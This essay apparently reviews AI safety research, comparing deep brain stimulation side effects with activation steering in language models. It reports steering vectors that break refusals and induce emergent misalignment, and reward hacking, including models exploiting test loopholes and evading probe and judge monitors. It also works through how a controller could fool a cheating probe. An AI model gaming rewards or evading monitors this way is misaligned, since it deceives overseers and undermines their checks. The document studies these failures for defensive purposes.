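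Impaired speech is the best-studied side effect. *Speech and Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease, Essential Tremor, and Dystonia* (Tripoliti, Tsuboi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 184 studies. In the few that compared stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus with the best medical treatment, stimulated patients became harder to understand, by 0.24 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.46). That average is modest, but individual studies disagree widely. In one, 78 percent of 32 patients became less intelligible over three years. Another followed 99 patients for two years and found no significant difference from medical treatment. Some of the variation comes from the electrode's position. Several studies link a left electrode placed too close to the midline with worse speech.

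The review identifies two pathways by which spreading current can affect speech. If it reaches the fibres that control the muscles of the face and throat, speech becomes strained and stiff. If it reaches the pathway from the cerebellum through the thalamus to the cortex, speech becomes poorly coordinated. The measured effect also depends on the test. Many patients held a single vowel more steadily with stimulation, but their connected speech got worse, so a clinic that tested only vowels would have recorded an improvement.

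When doctors stimulate the thalamus to treat tremor, slurred speech is the most common side effect of the current. *Management of essential tremor deep brain stimulation-induced side effects* reports rates of 9 to 75 percent across studies. The fibres involved in speech overlap with those through which stimulation relieves tremor, so it is hard to increase one effect without increasing the other.

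Lowering the current to reduce side effects can bring the original symptoms back. Remore and colleagues reviewed 60 patients from one hospital, 16 of whom had developed new dystonia (sustained, twisting muscle contractions) after the operation. In those 16, the active contacts lay about 1 millimetre from the subthalamic nucleus on average, compared with about 0.2 millimetres in patients who never had dystonia. Reprogramming helped 9 of the 16. In some patients, tremor or slowness returned when the voltage fell below 1.5 to 2 volts, so the team also stimulated through a second, higher contact.

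Changes in mood and impulse control are harder to attribute to the current. The subthalamic nucleus contains circuits involved in emotion and decisions as well as movement, and some patients become depressed, elated or impulsive after the operation. But doctors usually reduce dopamine drugs at the same time, and these drugs also affect mood and can cause compulsive gambling or spending. In the cohort of Remore and colleagues, the average daily dose fell by 607 milligrams within a year, from 1,112 milligrams before surgery. Comparing patients before and after surgery therefore can't separate the current's effects from the drugs', so the rates of these changes are less certain than those for speech.

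Side effects can also appear long after a trial has ended. *Long‐Term Outcomes on Pallidal Neurostimulation for Dystonia* reports that 42 percent of patients developed new side effects of stimulation between the fifth and tenth year of treatment, although the settings had stayed stable.

Adaptive stimulation might reduce these problems by delivering less current. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 small studies in which adaptive stimulation used about 55 percent less energy than continuous stimulation, and *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* suggests that this could avoid impairing speech. The energy saving is better established than the benefit to speech. How far a current spreads depends on its strength at that moment rather than its daily average, so a device that often rises to its upper limit may still reach the fibres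 involved in speech, though for shorter periods.

### Harmful answers from harmless directions

A language model's computations share one residual stream, so a change to the activations that is meant to affect one computation can disturb others.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested how much this matters for safety by steering models in directions that have nothing to do with it. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, all of which the unsteered models refused. The steering strength was

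α = c · μ,

where μ is the average length of the activation vectors at the chosen layer. For Llama 3.1 8B they set c to 0.75, so the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical activation. That is a large change, yet accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one point.

With 1,000 random directions, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 4.6 percent of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 3.8 percent. Incoherent answers counted as safe. A second language model judged the answers, and people who checked 100 of those it labeled harmful agreed on 94. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1 percent for sexual content to 13 percent for fraud.

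The researchers then steered Llama with 1,000 SAE features, which also produced harmful answers in 4.6 percent of cases. The two figures come from different layers, so they don't show that features and random directions are equally risky. In a smaller test that used one request, with the same layer and strength for both, features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions. Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request. The paper gives two different counts for how many did so for at least five requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a caption.

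The features' labels did not indicate which ones would weaken refusal. The most damaging feature, which responds to verbs such as "might" and "could", broke refusal on 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature for brand identity was also among the worst. A feature's effect on one category of request did not predict its effect on another, so a feature could pass a short safety test on a few requests and still break refusal on others. Some answers began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content, so a monitor that looks for cautious phrases at the start of an answer could mistake them for refusals.

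Random directions are a useful baseline, but no company would deploy one. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, instead studied vectors that a developer might add for ordinary reasons, where an attacker can send requests but has no access to the steering. One vector made the model write its answers in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. To find the direction u, they compared activations for the same questions with and without an instruction to use JSON. They then changed each activation h by

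h′ = h + c u, with c = z̄ − ⟨h, u⟩,

where u has length one and z̄ is the average projection on u when the prompt contains the instruction. After the change, the projection is exactly z̄. If z̄ is 8 and the present projection is 3, the program adds 5u. If the projection is 10, it subtracts 2u. Unlike activation capping, this rule corrects the projection in both directions.

A second vector reduced refusals in general. Xiong and colleagues made it from harmless instructions paired with response openings that either refused or complied, and added it at a fixed strength. The table shows the share of valid JSON answers and the attack success rate on the 400 HarmBench requests, sent without disguise.

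| Model | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, JSON steering | Attack success, steering against refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61% → 74% | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 63% → 69% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 69% → 81% | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The vector against refusals resembles over-treatment in DBS. It reduced refusals of harmless requests, as intended, but also reduced refusals of harmful ones. The trade-off was especially poor for Llama 3, where refusals of harmless requests fell from 2 percent to zero while attack success rose by 36.5 percentage points. The effect of JSON steering is more like current spreading into a neighbouring circuit, since a text format has no obvious connection with refusal.

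Steering also made deliberate attacks more effective. JSON steering raised the success rate of an existing automated jailbreak method from 71–77 percent of requests to 79.5–90.2 percent. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

### The first few words

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering does its damage at the start of the answer. A model's probability of writing an answer y to a request x can be split after the first k tokens:

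P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens).

Safety training mostly affects the opening words of an answer. A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and complies after opening with an agreement. Steering activations toward JSON output makes an opening bracket more likely, which leaves less probability for the words that usually begin a refusal. Once the model has started an answer in JSON, it tends to fill in the rest.

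To test this explanation, researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference, measured as KL divergence, was largest at the first few tokens and then dropped quickly. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the early change causes the harmful answers.

In a two-dimensional map of one late layer's activations, steering moved about 60 percent of harmful requests to the side where harmless ones lie. This evidence is weaker because the mapping method distorts distances, and the model may not use the boundary drawn on the map.

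### Does overlap with refusal explain the harm?

If refusal has its own direction in the activations, a steering vector might do harm simply by pointing away from it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models and vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. They computed a refusal direction r̂ from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then measured the cosine similarity between r̂ and each steering vector v, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

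The vectors raised attack success by up to 57 points and lowered it by up to 50, mostly when combined with simple jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, the change was usually under 15 points. It was hard to guess from a vector's name whether it would raise or lower attack success. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful answers, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights reduced them but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

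Cosine similarity predicted the effect much better. For each vector, the researchers computed a slope from the attack success rates at the two strongest settings, one positive and one negative:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3.

With one type of jailbreak, the correlation between this slope and the similarity to r̂ was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors increased attack success when they pointed away from refusal and reduced it when they pointed towards refusal. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relation.

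They then removed the overlap from each vector,

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂,

and measured again. If overlap were the whole cause, the effect on attack success should have disappeared. It shrank by only about 15 to 25 percent on average in the five larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed.

Korznikov and colleagues instead reject overlap with the refusal direction as the main explanation. Their 30 most harmful SAE features had an average similarity to that direction of 0.027, which is close to chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. They propose that steering disturbs the computation that leads to refusal. In their tests, random steering did more damage in the early and middle layers than in late ones, which is consistent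 with that view.

The two results may be compatible, because the slope used by Li and colleagues misses harm that is equal in both steering directions. For example, if attack success is 10 percent without steering and 30 percent with strong steering in either direction, the slope is zero even though steering adds 20 percentage points both ways. General disturbance could easily produce this pattern, while harm caused by overlap should reverse when the vector is reversed.

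There is evidence that steering can do harm either mainly in one direction or in both. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that harm in two Qwen models occurred mostly when they added the vectors and much less when they subtracted them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Korznikov and colleagues used for their features, adding and subtracting could both do harm. Under one type of jailbreak, strong steering raised attack success by 29.9 points when the vectors were added and 23.6 when they were subtracted. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore looks like a good predictor of harm for vectors that point clearly towards or away from refusal, but a vector with no overlap may still be unsafe.

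### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci also offer the best available answer to these findings. Instead of removing a refusal direction chosen in advance, they search for whatever direction within a given steering vector does the damage. They start with a random unit vector r̂, subtract its share from v, and restore the original length:

v* = [v − (r̂ · v) r̂] · ‖v‖ / ‖v − (r̂ · v) r̂‖.

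Training then adjusts r̂ to minimise

L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f).

L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of typical refusal words in the first four tokens after a harmful request. L_effect measures how much the model's output with the corrected vector differs from its output with the original vector on prompts about the target behaviour. L_false measures any increase in refusal words on harmless requests. εₑ and ε_f are tolerances. When a loss exceeds its tolerance, the algorithm raises the corresponding weight λ, which gives that loss more influence on training.

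The table shows attack success averaged over three target behaviours (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven conditions, one without a jailbreak and six that each use a different kind of jailbreak.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
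| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Both Qwen models became harder to attack than they were without steering, and Llama came within a point of its unsteered level. Three of the six jailbreaks were of kinds not included in training. A separate program judged whether the answers were harmful, so the result doesn't depend on the refusal wording used in training. On average, the corrected vectors kept 105 percent of the intended effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen2.5 14B.

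The constraints were essential for limiting false refusals. When training on Llama's corrigibility vector rewarded only safety, without either constraint, attack success fell slightly further, but false refusals rose by 50 points, to about half of the borderline but harmless requests.

Some individual results were worse than the averages. At one and a half times the usual strength, the original vector for steering Llama towards corrigibility raised one jailbreak's success rate 47.2 points above the unsteered level, and the corrected vector still raised it by 12.5 points. After correction, positive steering of Qwen2.5 14B kept only about 75 percent of its intended effect. The method also removes only the side effects on safety. On GSM8K, the original vectors lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points.

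Each vector needs its own correction, and training one takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre processor for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The harmful directions for different behaviours were related but not the same, with similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged three of these directions and removed the average from a new vector for sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering with that vector then raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. A correction trained for the vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

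### Vectors taken from a badly trained model

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as programs with security flaws, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model whose weights have not changed.

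They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then ran the original and the copy on the same programming requests and averaged the difference in activations at each chosen layer:

v = average of (h_finetuned − h_original).

Finally, they added 3v to the original model's activations while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent.

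Steering produced a higher share of harmful responses than fine-tuning in all six models on both StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and HEx-PHI, a set of 300. In Qwen3.5 27B, steering raised the share on StrongREJECT from 0 to 23.3 percent, compared with 19.8 percent for the fine-tuned copy. On HEx-PHI, the share was 35.3 percent with steering and 28.7 percent with fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 32B, steering produced harmful responses to 57.5 percent of StrongREJECT requests and 62.0 percent of HEx-PHI requests. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports also led to harmful responses in Qwen3.5 27B.

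Vectors from a copy trained on secure code, by contrast, produced no harmful answers on either test, and nearly every answer was coherent. The copy itself was less safe than the original model, with 9.9 and 15.0 percent harmful answers. So a vector need not carry over every effect of fine-tuning, and adding a difference between two models doesn't always cause harm. But Cao and colleagues did not scale the vectors to equal length, so part of the contrast could come from a smaller change, if training on secure code shifted the activations less.

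The exact rates may be unreliable, because a separate comparison of layers gave 33.6 percent instead of 23.3 with the same model, strength, layers and benchmark. Some other setting or ordinary variation between runs must affect the rate considerably. The tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment originally referred to harmful answers to open-ended questions. Earlier work found that models with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harm. The study therefore shows a broad loss of refusal more clearly than a general change in the model's behavior.

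Its experiment with different strengths shows that testing a controller only at its weakest and strongest settings can miss the danger. In one set of layers, a coefficient of 1 produced 0.3 percent harmful answers, a coefficient of 2.5 produced 37.4 percent, and a coefficient of 5 produced none. There were no harmful answers at 5 because the model was writing nonsense, with only 4 of its 313 answers coherent.

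Steering activations only on the prompt and the first three tokens of the answer was enough to produce long harmful answers. This supports the idea that early tokens matter, although the model could still attend to the prompt's altered activations throughout the rest of the answer.

### From fixed vectors to learned controllers

Most of this evidence concerns fixed vectors applied to small, older open models. Apart from the Qwen3.5 models, nearly all date from 2023 or 2024, and most have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and have had different safety training, so the percentages may not apply to them. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Li and colleagues found that attack success under one jailbreak changed by an average of 1.4 points for the smallest Qwen model and by 12.7 to 20.6 points for the three larger ones.

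Learned controllers share the basic hazard because they make the same kind of change. The controller of Cho and colleagues adds one SAE feature at every token, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that adding features with harmless labels can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Their features came from a different model and a different SAE, so the number of dangerous features among the controller's roughly 16,000 is unknown. Feedback alone isn't enough to prevent harm. JSON steering adjusts its strength based on the current activation, but it still increased harmful answers because its readout measured only the output's format.

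The rates for random directions and features are weak evidence about a controller trained by reward to choose its features. If the reward includes correct refusals, training may steer the controller away from features that weaken them. If the reward counts only correct answers to mathematics problems, training does not discourage such features, and it may even favour them if they also make the model more willing to attempt an answer. The controller trained on multiple-choice questions made Gemma 2 2B worse at mathematics, which shows that unrewarded abilities can suffer, but that test did not measure safety.

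A learned controller also combines changes in ways that these experiments did not test. It may add one feature at the first token and a different one at the second, and two features that are safe separately may be unsafe in sequence. But a controller could also do less harm than a fixed vector if it learned to act rarely or to leave the first few tokens alone, neither of which is possible under the rule of Cho and colleagues.

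Li and Kasneci's correction is difficult to extend to such a controller. It takes 90 minutes per vector, so correcting 16,000 features one by one would take 24,000 hours, or about 1,000 days, on a single processor, and would still not cover combinations of features. Removing one shared direction from everything the controller adds would take much less computation. But in the sycophancy test, an averaged direction removed only about half of the harm, which suggests that a shared correction would be incomplete.

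## How could a controller raise its reward without doing its job?

A reward can leave out things that matter, such as refusals, or, worse, favour the wrong behaviour. Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train on a proxy reward, such as a program's check, another model's rating or a readout.

A controller could hack such a reward, raising the score without doing its job, by at least four routes:

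- It could exploit the grader, by steering the model towards answers that the scoring program accepts although the task isn't done.
- It could favour style over substance, if the grader gives higher marks to headings, lists and a confident tone.
- It could move the readout without the behaviour, for instance by pushing activations to the "honest" side of a deception probe while the model goes on deceiving.
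- It could suppress the sign of a problem and leave the problem. A controller rewarded for fewer expressions of doubt might remove the doubt from the text and keep the errors.

Only the preference for style has been clearly demonstrated in a learned activation controller. Most of the evidence for the other routes comes from language models whose weights were trained with RL, so applying it to controllers is an inference.

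### Two directions, quality and style

Suppose that a controller can push activations along two directions. One improves the quality of an answer and the other makes its style more polished. Let q and s be the sizes of the two pushes. The grader's score changes by

P = q + 3s,

while the value to the reader changes by

V = q − 0.5s,

because the polish takes up space and hides mistakes. Training follows the gradient of the proxy, (1, 3), and has no access to the gradient of the true value, (1, −0.5). A step of length one along the proxy gradient consists of about 0.32 of quality and 0.95 of style. Its effects are

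ΔP = (1 + 9)/√10 ≈ 3.16
ΔV = (1 − 1.5)/√10 ≈ −0.16.

Quality did improve, but the extra style cost the reader more than the quality gained.

Steering more weakly reduces the harm but doesn't turn it into a benefit. Half a step changes the proxy by 1.58 and the true value by −0.08, which is half the loss from a full step. The dot product of the two gradients, 1 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5, is negative, so every step along the proxy gradient loses value, however short. A cap on the coefficient therefore only limits the damage in this example, and a penalty on KL divergence would do the same if it only shortened the step. Changing the step's direction can make it beneficial. If the controller cannot change style, a unit step raises both the proxy and the true value by 1. If the grader's weight on style drops from 3 to anything below 2, the dot product becomes positive and following the proxy helps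 the reader.

Real graders and readers are less linear. A little formatting usually helps, so a more realistic value might be V = q + 0.5s − s². At distance t along the same proxy gradient, this gives

V ≈ 0.79t − 0.90t².

The true value now rises until t is about 0.44, returns to zero at 0.88, and is negative beyond that. A limit on strength would work well here if someone knew where to set it, but they couldn't work that out from the proxy, which keeps rising throughout.

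### A grader with three loopholes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed this rise and fall in Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which they trained to write programs. They rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed, but the set of tests was incomplete and had three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, including the right answer. A complete set of tests, not used for the reward, measured whether the programs worked.

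The pass rate on the rewarded tests rose to 86 percent, but the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. Until that peak, a developer watching only the reward would have correctly concluded that training was helping.

The model's written reasoning also changed. In one example, at step 40 it used the object that equals everything and treated it as a correct solution. By step 140 it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem, but submitted it anyway because the tests would accept it. Beigi and colleagues also found that the model got better at predicting what the tests would accept before it began to exploit them often.

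These results concern changes to weights, but one of the experiments is directly relevant to steering. The researchers found activation directions associated with judging correctness, predicting the grader's verdict and reasoning about exploits. Removing all of them reduced exploitation and left coding ability largely intact. Adding them might therefore increase exploitation, and a controller rewarded by the same tests could learn to do so.

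The controllers described earlier had fewer ways to raise their reward without doing their job, because they mostly answered fixed questions. However, Cho and colleagues used the same refusal detector to train and grade their controller, which could have learned to exploit that detector.

### A controller that learned formatting

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL) provides the closest evidence of reward hacking by an activation controller. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built it to find out what training on human preferences teaches a model. They left the weights of Gemma 2 2B and 9B frozen and trained an adapter, a single layer of weights that reads the residual-stream vector x at layer 12. For each SAE feature, the adapter computes a number z and from it a change v:

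z = Wx + b,  v = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0).

The adapter changes a feature only when the magnitude of z exceeds the threshold τ. With τ at 0.2, a z of 0.5 strengthens the feature by 0.3, a z of −0.5 weakens it by 0.3, and a z of 0.1 has no effect. The SAE's decoder turns the list of changes into a vector, which the program adds to the residual stream. On average, the adapter steers 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

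Training used pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a scoring model had marked one as better. Let ℓ be the average log-probability that the steered model gives to each token of an answer. The preference loss, called SimPO, is

L = −log σ(β[ℓ(better) − ℓ(worse)] − γ),

where σ is the logistic function, β is 10 and γ is 5. If the model finds both answers equally likely, the loss is about 5.0. It falls to 0.69 when the better answer leads by 0.5 per token. A further penalty on the size of v keeps the number of steered features small.

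The adapter is trained with SimPO, an offline objective, so despite the method's name it does not learn by trial and error. It only learns to make existing answers more or less likely. The model never writes an answer during training, so the adapter is never trained on the text that its own steering produces. SimPO also has no penalty for moving away from the original model. The experiment shows what can happen when a controller optimises a proxy, but a controller rewarded for finished answers might have avoided some of these failures, since even a crude grader can give gibberish a low score.

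The table compares the unsteered models with the adapter, with a second adapter that could not use style features, and with models whose weights SimPO had changed. Lower loss is better. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Preference loss | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, unsteered | 6.99 | 53.45% | 30.11% | 55.77% | 8.48% |
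| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05% | 41.95% | 56.10% | 0.98% |
| 2B, FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 1.97% | 42.34% | 60.13% | 2.93% |
| 2B, weights trained | 2.19 | 4.40% | 50.28% | 61.35% | – |
| 9B, unsteered | 6.09 | 75.73% | 33.86% | 61.02% | 34.71% |
| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00% | 43.69% | 62.08% | 0.20% |
| 9B, FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 18.57% | 40.49% | 62.80% | 5.57% |
| 9B, weights trained | 2.74 | 77.78% | 58.24% | 59.4% | – |

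On the 9B model, the adapter reached a lower preference loss than training all the weights did, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.73 percent to zero and the win rate fell from 34.71 to 0.20 percent. The loss was supposed to produce answers that people prefer, so this fits the definition of reward hacking, to the extent that an offline loss can stand in for a reward.

Some of these numbers probably reflect the format of the answers. An unsteered 9B model that solves three quarters of the mathematics problems should easily score above 34 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25. Cho and colleagues measured 52 percent for the unsteered Gemma 2 2B, which scored 30 here. Something about the prompt or the scoring must have lowered the unsteered models' scores, so the adapter's gain of 10 to 12 points on MMLU is poor evidence of better knowledge.

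A score of exactly zero on GSM8K is also suspicious, because a model that still wrote readable numbers would get a few problems right. The published samples of the adapter's answers run words together, scatter formatting marks and switch languages. A scoring program that looks for the final number in a set format could easily miss it in such text. None of the samples is about mathematics, so it's unknown how much of the drop came from lost reasoning and how much from lost formatting. But a formatting fault in the scoring can't explain the win rate, because the judge there read whole answers, so the adapter had ruined the model's writing itself.

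An older version of the adapter for the 2B model, which used a different SAE and allowed negative feature values, shows how little the preference loss reflects such damage. Its loss was 2.60, almost the same as the final version's 2.58, but it scored 44.05 percent on GSM8K, compared with 7.05 percent for the final version. Choosing the version with the lower loss would have meant choosing the one that was far worse at mathematics.

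### Was style the cause?

To see what the adapter had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the SAE features by their labels. "Alignment" features concerned topics such as honesty, ethics and safety, and "style" features concerned things such as punctuation, lists and headings. Steering reduced the share of alignment features among the active ones by 44 percent in the 2B model and 54 percent in the 9B model. It increased the share of style features by 155 percent in the 2B model and 256 percent in the 9B model, where they rose from about 12 to about 42 percent of active features.

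Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one category of features at a time. In the 2B model, switching off the alignment features barely raised the loss, from 2.58 to 2.63, but switching off the style features raised it to 5.12. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 without the alignment changes and to 3.21 without the style changes. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and roughly five times as much in the larger one. Allowing for errors in sorting the features, they estimated that these ratios were at least about 22 and 3.

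The paper's term for this, "style-hacking", fits the 2B model well, where style features account for 58 percent of the improvement in loss. In the 9B model they account for only 21 percent, and switching off both categories left more than half of the improvement. Most of what the larger adapter learned therefore lies in features sorted into neither category. The per-feature comparison is also less informative than it looks, because it divides by every feature in a category, including those the adapter hardly uses. Part of the ratio therefore repeats the finding that the adapter steers style features more.

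Retraining without style features gave mixed results. The win rate recovered a little in both models, and the text became readable again. TruthfulQA improved by 4 points in the 2B model and by less than 1 in the 9B model. GSM8K rose from 0 to 18.57 percent in the 9B model but fell from 7.05 to 1.97 percent in the 2B model. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the 2B model uses the same features for style and much else. Style features accounted for about half of its total feature activity, compared with 16 to 21 percent in the 9B model.

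Retraining the 9B model's adapter without the features sorted as style raised its loss only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.62. The retrained adapter probably still had many style features to use, because in a sample of 300 features, only 23 of the 67 that a human annotator counted as style were sorted as style. The small increase may therefore not mean that the adapter found other features that did nearly as well.

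The adapter's choices also depended less on the subject than one might expect. For questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music of the 1920s, it steered the same three features most strongly: legal terms, the start of a document and mathematical notation. It did adapt somewhat to context, since the best fixed vector did worse, with a loss of 5.39 on the 2B model. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the lack of a KL penalty let the adapter push style features to extreme values that overwrote the content, but they did not test a version with the penalty. The two-direction example suggests that the penalty would help only if moderate steering towards style were harmless.

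### Stimulation as its own reward

Brain stimulation can be a reward in itself. The psychologist James Olds noticed this while giving quarter-second bursts of current to a rat through an implanted electrode. The rat kept returning to the part of the enclosure where it had last received a burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats with a lever that stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a tract in the reward system, may press it for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion.

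Doctors implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself and found the stimulation erotic. According to the case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst stage she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, then demanded the stimulator back. Portenoy et al. (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, concluded from the case that deep brain stimulation can be addictive. One case is enough to show that such addiction can occur, but not to estimate how often it does.

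Doctors face a subtler version of the problem when a patient asks for more current because it feels good. Lone Frank's Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder, severe anxiety and electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and his anxiety out of 10. At 2 volts he rated his well-being 3 and his anxiety 6. At 4 volts his well-being reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. At 5 volts he felt almost uncontrollable ecstasy, and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked to be made a little happier, and Synofzik refused.

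A controller rewarded for those two ratings would have chosen 4 volts, where both were at their best. Synofzik chose less because he thought that a person needs room for natural changes of mood and that good events should still make a difference, which the ratings didn't measure. In a 2012 article, he and two colleagues argued that doctors have no duty to exceed established therapeutic levels on request. They didn't consider it necessarily unethical to raise someone's happiness this way, but pointed to the high cost and the lack of evidence that it benefits the person. Frank objects that everybody is an expert on their own mood. They disagree about what the treatment should achieve, and measuring mood more accurately wouldn't settle that.

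Such wishes are not unusual. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that 7 of 18 interviewed patients described periods of unusual energy and elation, lasting about two days, after their stimulation settings were changed. Most enjoyed these periods and wished they would last longer, though two also found them a bit too much.

A patient's visible reaction is also an unreliable guide. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* discusses using smiles and laughter to choose settings, but notes that nobody knows how well they predict the outcome and that the current may produce the expression directly. A clinician relying on smiles could therefore choose a setting that changes the patient's expression without improving the disorder, much as a controller could change the readout without changing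 the model's behaviour.

The comparison with a trained controller has limits. The rat and the patient learn with the same brain that the current stimulates, so the stimulation can change what they want. An activation controller learns in separate weights, from a number that a grader usually computes outside the model. Strengthening a feature for pleasure in the language model raises the controller's reward only if the grader gives the resulting text a higher score. The controller's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a tendency to over-stimulate would not grow with use, though it could be present from the start. The woman with the thalamic electrode also knew that something was wrong and asked for help, which we should not expect a controller to do.

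The parallel becomes closer if designers compute the reward from activations that the controller itself can change.

### Putting a readout into the reward

Suppose a controller's reward is 1 if the model's program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, minus the score p of a probe that detects cheating. An honest attempt passes 35 percent of the time and has a p of 0.05, so its average reward is 0.30. Cheating always passes, but the probe's input is then 2, which gives a p of 0.88 and a reward of 0.12. So far, the penalty makes cheating less rewarding than an honest attempt.

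Suppose the controller now adds an SAE feature with a coefficient of 50, and the feature's direction has a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the probe's weights. If both vectors have length one, the probe's input falls by 5, from 2 to −3, and p drops to 0.05. Cheating then earns a reward of 0.95. The feature's label need not mention honesty. The controller has thousands of features to choose from, so it might pick one like this by chance during training and then be reinforced for it.

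None of the controller studies described so far tested whether a controller could do this, but experiments show that trained models can raise their reward without doing their task. In the most detailed experiment, which appeared in November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*) trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests. They penalised answers flagged by a monitor, which was either a probe on the model's activations or a larger language model acting as judge. With both kinds of monitor, most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

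The rewards explain why a monitor's weak spots matter so much. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, so cheating earned 3.5 without a monitor. Take a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Being honest earns more reward. But if the model learns a way of cheating that the monitor catches only half the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.0. Wong and colleagues tested this idea with artificial monitors that made random errors, so the model had no pattern to learn. At 70 and 90 percent accuracy, these monitors worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

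The model evaded the judge mainly by making its cheating look legitimate. It added explanations after the code in 5 percent of cheating answers without a monitor and in 29 percent with the judge. The share of cheating answers that printed test cases with labels rose from 5 to 21 percent. These tricks also worked on judges not used in training, whose accuracy fell by 30 to 34 percent.

The model first cheated in ways that the probe already missed. Later its activations changed too. On the same answers, the probe's scores were on average 0.24 lower for the trained model than for the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the penalty was proportional to the score and set to its heaviest level, 40 percent of runs ended with the model writing only wrong answers while shifting its activations to lower the score. This is the clearest known case of a model changing a readout without producing the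 intended behaviour.

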